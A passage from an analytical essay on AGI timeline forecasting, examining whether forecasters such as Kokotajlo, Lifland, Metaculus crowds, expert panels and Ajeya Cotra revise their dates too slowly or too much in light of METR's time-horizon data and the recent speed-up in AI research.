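Higher spending may have caused much of the broader speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend money on staff, experiments and running AI agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to more than $780,000 a day, so such fast growth has to end soon.

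People could also end the surge on purpose. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A forecaster who expects an agreed slowdown should give more weight to the later AGI date, even if she thinks the technology could keep improving at the faster rate.

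### Reasons to expect a lasting regime

The simplest evidence for a lasting regime is that the faster rate has continued. Epoch's index sped up around April 2024 and was still rising at about the same pace in September 2026, more than nine quarters later. The forecaster in the earlier example started with a 30% belief in a lasting regime and gave a burst a 20% chance of ending each quarter. After nine fast quarters, that forecaster's belief in a lasting regime would rise to 76%.

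AI's growing role in AI research could also keep progress fast, since models may help build better models, which then help even more. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up to its use of AI. Anthropic is improving 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9. If all the other causes faded, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.7 times as fast as before.

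In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but that one-off causes like these don't seem to explain why it has lasted this long. But the speed-up is only a year old, and several one-off gains in a row could have sustained it. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

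Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The public report omits the majority of what METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR also needs the company's cooperation to get access. A forecaster who can't see the evidence has reason to give the 80% figure less weight than METR does.

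The people with access don't fully agree either. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. At OpenAI, too, humans remain central to research, and its agents' success rates range from 25% at writing some kinds of code to 79% at monitoring training runs.

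If each new model speeds up AI research more than the last, the rate of progress will keep rising. A forecaster who considers only a temporary burst and a steady faster rate would then revise her date too slowly, because both hypotheses would be wrong. So far, Epoch's index shows no such rise across the industry. Anthropic's internal scores might be an early sign of one, or Anthropic might have caught up with other companies and will now improve at the same pace as they do.

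### When the data could settle it

If a temporary burst could have ended in any of the past nine quarters, each fast quarter is some evidence against such a burst. But Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 on. He would have expected fast progress until now, so the fast quarters aren't evidence against his view.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a lasting regime and otherwise expects the kind of burst Ord describes, equally likely to end in any of the eight quarters of 2027 and 2028. Fast progress through the end of 2026 leaves her at 30%, while the forecaster who thought a burst had a 20% chance of ending each quarter reaches 76% by September. Both apply Bayes' rule to the same data. If progress is still fast at the end of 2027, her probability of a lasting regime rises to 46%, because half of the quarters in which a burst could have ended will have passed. If progress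 is still fast in the middle of 2028, it reaches 63%.

Even these dates may be too early, because she also needs time to notice a slowdown. With measurements as precise as those for GPT-5, she might need a year to tell the new rate from the old one, and METR's recent estimates have been less precise. If a burst ended in early 2027, she might not be sure of it until 2028.

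## What the records of AGI forecasts show

Judging whether a forecaster revised too little requires knowing how strong she thought the evidence was and how long she expected the surge to last. Most public AGI forecasts give only a date. A few forecasters also publish their reasons, and some have answered short-term questions that have since resolved.

### Two forecasters who publish their reasons

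Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have unusually full records of their AGI forecasts. Both belong to AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. They define AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. AI Futures Project lists their median forecasts up to January 2026, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds that both medians then moved earlier by about a year and a half.

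| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Most of Kokotajlo's revision came in 2020, when his median forecast for AGI moved from roughly 2050 to 2030. It reached 2027 in December 2022 and stayed there for two years, while ChatGPT led many other people to bring their dates forward. He wrote that things had gone mostly as he expected since early 2022, so he had little reason to change his forecast.

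Lifland's record looks more suspicious. He has made nine revisions since 2021, counting a half-year change in January 2026, and in six of the eight consecutive pairs both revisions went in the same direction. If we assume, as Nordhaus does, that revisions average zero, the correlation between consecutive revisions is about 0.6. But with nine revisions the standard error is 0.33, so this could be chance. A single pair, the moves from 2060 to 2050 and then to 2038, also accounts for 70% of the figure. The forecasts are medians, which can drift even when the forecaster makes no error.

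Several of his revisions had little to do with new AI models. In mid-2024 he moved his forecast earlier, partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI soon. In July 2025 he moved it later, partly because the group had corrected its computer model. We can't use these revisions to judge how much weight he gives to evidence of AI progress.

### Why forecasts moved later in 2025

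Time horizons kept growing at the fast rate throughout 2025. In the earlier example, each fast quarter made it more likely that the fast rate would last, and so moved the forecast AGI date earlier. But Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, by about three and four years respectively, between early 2025 (January or April) and January 2026.

Part of the explanation is that some forecasters had expected progress to get even faster. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes two opposing effects on the probability of full automation of AI research by 2033. The trend's steady, fast pace is a reason to trust it, which raises the probability. But unusually fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite plausible and didn't happen, which lowers it. The post concludes that the second effect is at least as large as the first. Kokotajlo gave a similar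 reason in November, when he wrote that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that progress speeds up further and AGI arrives in 2028, a 30% chance that the current fast rate lasts and AGI arrives in 2032, and a 20% chance that progress returns to the old rate and AGI arrives in 2045. Her mean date is 2032.6. She then sees another year at the current fast rate, which she thought had a 10% chance in the first case, 90% in the second and 40% in the third. Her probabilities for the three cases become 12.5%, 67.5% and 20%, and her mean date becomes 2034.1. She has updated correctly, and a year of fast progress has moved her mean date a year and a half later.

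A conservative forecaster with the same expectations would also have moved their forecast later, but by less, so the direction of the 2025 revisions doesn't favour either explanation. It does show that an observer can't tell whether a year brought good or bad news for AGI without knowing what the forecaster expected.

In 2025, many other forecasters with public records also moved their AGI dates later, and in the first months of 2026 they moved them earlier. However, their definitions of AGI differ, and some changed their definitions during this period. The records also aren't independent of each other. For example, when Kokotajlo gave his later date in August 2025, he cited a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

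### Why they moved earlier in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland also revised their forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive. This is AI that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These are large changes for three months. Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from nearly four years to just over two.

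One reason was that Kokotajlo and Lifland both now thought time horizons were growing faster. They had estimated that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. After seeing METR's new tasks and the results for several new models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. In doublings per year, the old estimate is 2.2, METR's figure is 4.1, and the new estimates are 3.0 for Kokotajlo and 2.7 for Lifland. Kokotajlo therefore closed about 43% of the gap and Lifland about 25%. In the model of permanent and temporary changes, closing 43% is correct for someone who thinks the variance of permanent shocks is about a third that of the noise, and closing 25% is correct if they think it is about a twelfth. A conservative forecaster who considered permanent changes more common could make the same revisions.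 Both men may also have had good reasons to doubt the 89-day figure, which is for the 50% time horizon, while their forecasts of an automated coder rely on the 80% horizon.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At one doubling every four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months, so a good part of his revision did not depend on whether the surge would last.

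### What they said they would conclude

The group has also published forecasts that depend on the pace of events. In April it wrote that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events continued about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated the actual pace at 70–90%. It gave mid-2027 as the date implied by a pace of 75%, and early 2028 for 60%. Yet the group's forecasts became only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo moved his model's date only one month earlier to allow for the 75% figure.

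Kokotajlo's statements give the date on which an automated coder would arrive at a given pace, not what he would believe if he measured that pace. He also had three other methods, which together gave a later date. So he wasn't necessarily being conservative, even if he seems to have stopped short of his own stated conclusion. Part of the rise from 65% came from a change in the set of predictions the group compared with reality, not from news about AI. From August, its forecasts also assumed that progress would go as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown should have moved their forecast earlier for that reason alone.

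Another published expectation is closer to a proper test. On the AI Futures Project blog, a reader asked whether a year of new data should make the group less uncertain, and a member replied that it should on average. The member said the group would probably be at least slightly more confident if its forecast dates for AGI became earlier or stayed about the same, and might be less confident if they became later. In August the dates were slightly earlier and the group felt somewhat more confident. This is what a coherent forecaster would do, but the prediction was vague enough to be easy to fulfil.

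The August update also shows how long the forecasters expect fast trends to last. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they used a rate of five to seven times a year because they expected growth to slow soon. Kokotajlo also estimated that coding at AI companies was twice as fast as it would be without AI, and that an automated coder would arrive when it was twenty times as fast. The gain over unaided speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times that speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

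Staff surveys at Anthropic, after some corrections, suggested one doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. With this more cautious figure, an automated coder arrives about 21 months after August 2026, in spring 2028. With 3.5 months, it would arrive about half a year earlier, in late 2027.

These are stated judgments about persistence and the reliability of the data, as the learning explanation would predict. But people can also choose such numbers to protect an old date. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views when it picked the inputs, although it tried not to look at the results. Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same date and took this as a reason for confidence, but they would also give similar dates if his old forecast had influenced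 his choices.

Lifland's caution seems to have helped him before. In April 2025 the group's model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in December 2028. He predicted 2030 because he suspected the model had undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

### Medians from a changing crowd

Two questions about AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus have each attracted nearly two thousand forecasters. The first is when a "weakly general" AI will appear, which must, among other things, pass a Turing test, score well on the math section of a college entrance exam and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second is when a "general" AI will appear, which must also have robotic abilities, such as assembling a model car. Progress in coding is only partly relevant to the second question, so someone who cares mainly about coding may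 think its forecasters are slow to revise.

Metaculus forecasters have sometimes revised their forecasts quickly. Their median date for weakly general AI was 2036 in February 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The Decoder reported that it later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, around the time ChatGPT appeared. By August 2025 it had risen to April 2027, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Some of that rise was unavoidable, since January 2026 was approaching and no such AI had arrived.

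The median forecast for general AI on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2040 at the end of October 2022 and April 2030 by February 2025. A year later it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. A copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gives September 2032.

It isn't clear whether the crowd's forecasts then moved earlier too, because two copies of Metaculus's question list from July 2026 give different dates. One gives September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, while the other gives August 2028 and October 2032. The date for general AI moved nearly two years earlier in four months if the first copy is right, but hardly moved if the second is.

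Even an accurate series of medians wouldn't show how individuals revise, because many forecasters answer once and rarely come back. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the lag this causes but doesn't remove it. Suppose forecasters' dates are spread evenly over the ten years from 2031 to 2040, and some news should move every date five years earlier. Each month, a fifth of those who haven't yet updated return and make the full revision. If all forecasts count equally, the median moves one year earlier in the first month, 0.8 years in the second and 0.64 in the third. The median closes a fifth of the remaining gap each month, as a single forecaster with a gain of 0.2 would, even though each person who revises does so fully and at once.

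Forecasts that are never updated slow the median's movement, whether toward earlier or later dates. A forecaster who predicted in 2023 that AGI would arrive in 2026, and never returned to update, would have kept the median too early in 2025, when active forecasters were moving their dates later.

The median can also move without anyone changing their forecast. The question about general AI grew from 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 to about 1,800 in March 2026. If the first 1,500 had given dates spread evenly from the start of 2027 to the end of 2041, their median would have been mid-2034. Adding 300 newcomers who all gave dates before 2030 would move the median to the start of 2033. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI, so newcomers may well differ from the public, and may also differ from earlier members.

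Metaculus medians are a poor test of conservatism. A fair test would compare the probabilities of AGI by a fixed year that the same people gave on two different dates.

### Surveys of different people

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, it was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the year before.

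However, only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016, as Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the 2016 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the median was 2138. A change of thirteen years is small compared with a difference of 77 years between two versions of nearly the same question.

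Alexander compared the dates that respondents gave for 32 specific milestones in 2016 and 2022. The median milestone's predicted date moved three years later. He suspects that many researchers hadn't thought about such questions before and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five or ten. A date that recedes isn't always a mistake, as the example of a constant yearly chance showed. But the 2022 respondents also predicted that an AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although judges agreed that one had reached this milestone in 2019, the year the 2016 respondents had predicted. Conservatism can't explain why the forecast moved eight years in the wrong direction after the event had happened. It is more likely that respondents didn't know about the event or were confused about why anyone would ask.

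Surveys that return to the same people are more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute started a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in 2025. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 that 264 experts and superforecasters made nine months apart. On a ten-point scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

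These averages hide a lot of disagreement about the direction. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point, while 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some of this is probably noise. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers more carefully and decided he was close to Lifland. He said his views weren't very stable on reflection. Such noise also weakens Nordhaus's test. A forecaster who happens to report too early a date one month will usually report a later one the next, so her revisions will tend to alternate, which can obscure a real drift.

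The panel has given only one set of AGI dates so far, in April and May 2026, so the institute can't test for revisions until it asks the same people again. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happens. A person who held both medians would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

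### Short questions that have resolved

Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI would achieve in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

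A single result like this can exaggerate the forecasting error. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the record is the best score among many models. However, the panel was forecasting the record, so it should have allowed for that luck.

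In the institute's next example, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over the eight months left in the year is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which is roughly the rate before the surge. Doubling every 89 days would have brought the horizon to about 11 hours. The median expert therefore forecast almost as if the surge had already ended.

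The experts' longer-term forecast was even lower. They gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, reaching eight would take 1.2 doublings over three or four years, or about three years per doubling. Perhaps they expected a severe slowdown. Or they may have answered the two questions separately without noticing what their answers implied together, as the researchers who gave both 2061 and 2138 probably did.

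The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, had 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%, to the results that AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

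The same forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Wrong expectations about particular technologies can explain errors in both directions, but a general reluctance to predict change can't.

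### Conservatism or a mistake about persistence

Repeated errors in one direction don't establish conservatism, because the short-term questions about AI all depend on the same surge in progress. Most of these results also compare one forecast with one outcome, but detecting conservatism requires seeing how far someone revised their forecast after receiving evidence.

Arguments from the 2022 tournament give direct evidence that people disagreed about whether recent trends would last. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the institute to summarize those arguments, quotes a team whose members had very different AGI dates. The team thought the main difference was that some members were projecting very recent trends forward, while others took the long view, remembering that AI had been around for about 75 years and that many optimistic predictions had failed.

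Such doubts were reasonable in 2022, but by April 2026 progress had been fast for about two years. The forecaster in the earlier example, who started with a 30% belief in a lasting regime, would have reached 72% after eight quarters. Even if the fast progress were only a burst, it would have an 80% chance of continuing for another quarter, so her median would not have assumed an immediate return to the old rate. Someone who started at 5% would have reached only 24%, but even she would give the fast progress better than even odds of lasting two more quarters.

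So ordinary doubt about whether a surge will last isn't enough to explain the panel's time-horizon forecast. Conservatism could explain it. Many experts may instead not have followed METR's chart, or may have seen only the 2019–2025 average and not believed that the rate had changed. They could also have expected METR's tasks to become too easy to measure further gains. The institute didn't ask how long the experts thought the fast rate would last, and their answers would have helped to choose between these explanations.

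Ajeya Cotra did give uncertainty about a trend as a reason for her forecast. In January 2026, when METR's longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted what the record would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she raised this to 24 because it was unclear whether the faster recent trend was real. At the faster trend's pace of one doubling every 89 days, the record would reach about 77 hours by then. Her 80th percentile was only 40 hours, so she thought the fast trend was unlikely to last all year.

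She revised her forecast quickly once new evidence arrived. Less than two months later, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she raised it by over two doublings, to more than 100 hours. METR's estimate was very imprecise. She also had other evidence, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, but the revision still looks more like overreaction to a noisy signal than conservatism.

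Yet she kept her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters had told her that this seemed high, but after seeing the new evidence she again thought it was about right. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead and tasks such as planning a wedding still far off. She did not think she needed to raise her larger forecasts automatically, because she had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

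Someone who looked only at the 10% could call her conservative, and someone who looked only at the time horizon could say she overreacted. Her reasons show that she thought the evidence was much more relevant to one question than to the other. If she is wrong about that, she misjudged how reliable the signal was, rather than revising too little out of habit.

### What the changes of direction imply

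The reversals of 2025 and 2026 suggest that these forecasters weren't merely clinging to old dates. Over nine months, Lifland pushed his median back by four years, and then over three months he brought it forward by about a year and a half. Someone strongly attached to his previous forecast would find it hard to make either change.

Conservatism is harder to rule out, because a conservative forecaster also changes direction when the news does. Lifland would have published the same dates if his evidence had justified moving eight years later and then three years earlier but he had moved only half as far each time.

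Overreaction could also explain the reversals. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median was back to about where it had been the previous August. If forecasters often undo their recent revisions, successive revisions will be negatively correlated, which suggests that the forecasters are giving too much weight to the latest results. But a single reversal could be chance, or the evidence from 2025 and 2026 could have pointed in opposite directions.

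Neither Kokotajlo's nor Lifland's record matches the simplest model of learning, in which a forecaster moves the date earlier in many small steps during a burst of progress, then later in one large step when the burst stops. Their dates moved later in several steps of up to two years while fast progress continued, then about a year and a half earlier in a single step. A model that adds a third possibility, that progress would speed up further, fits the records better. But it has more adjustable beliefs, and nobody recorded the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to those possibilities before the evidence came in.
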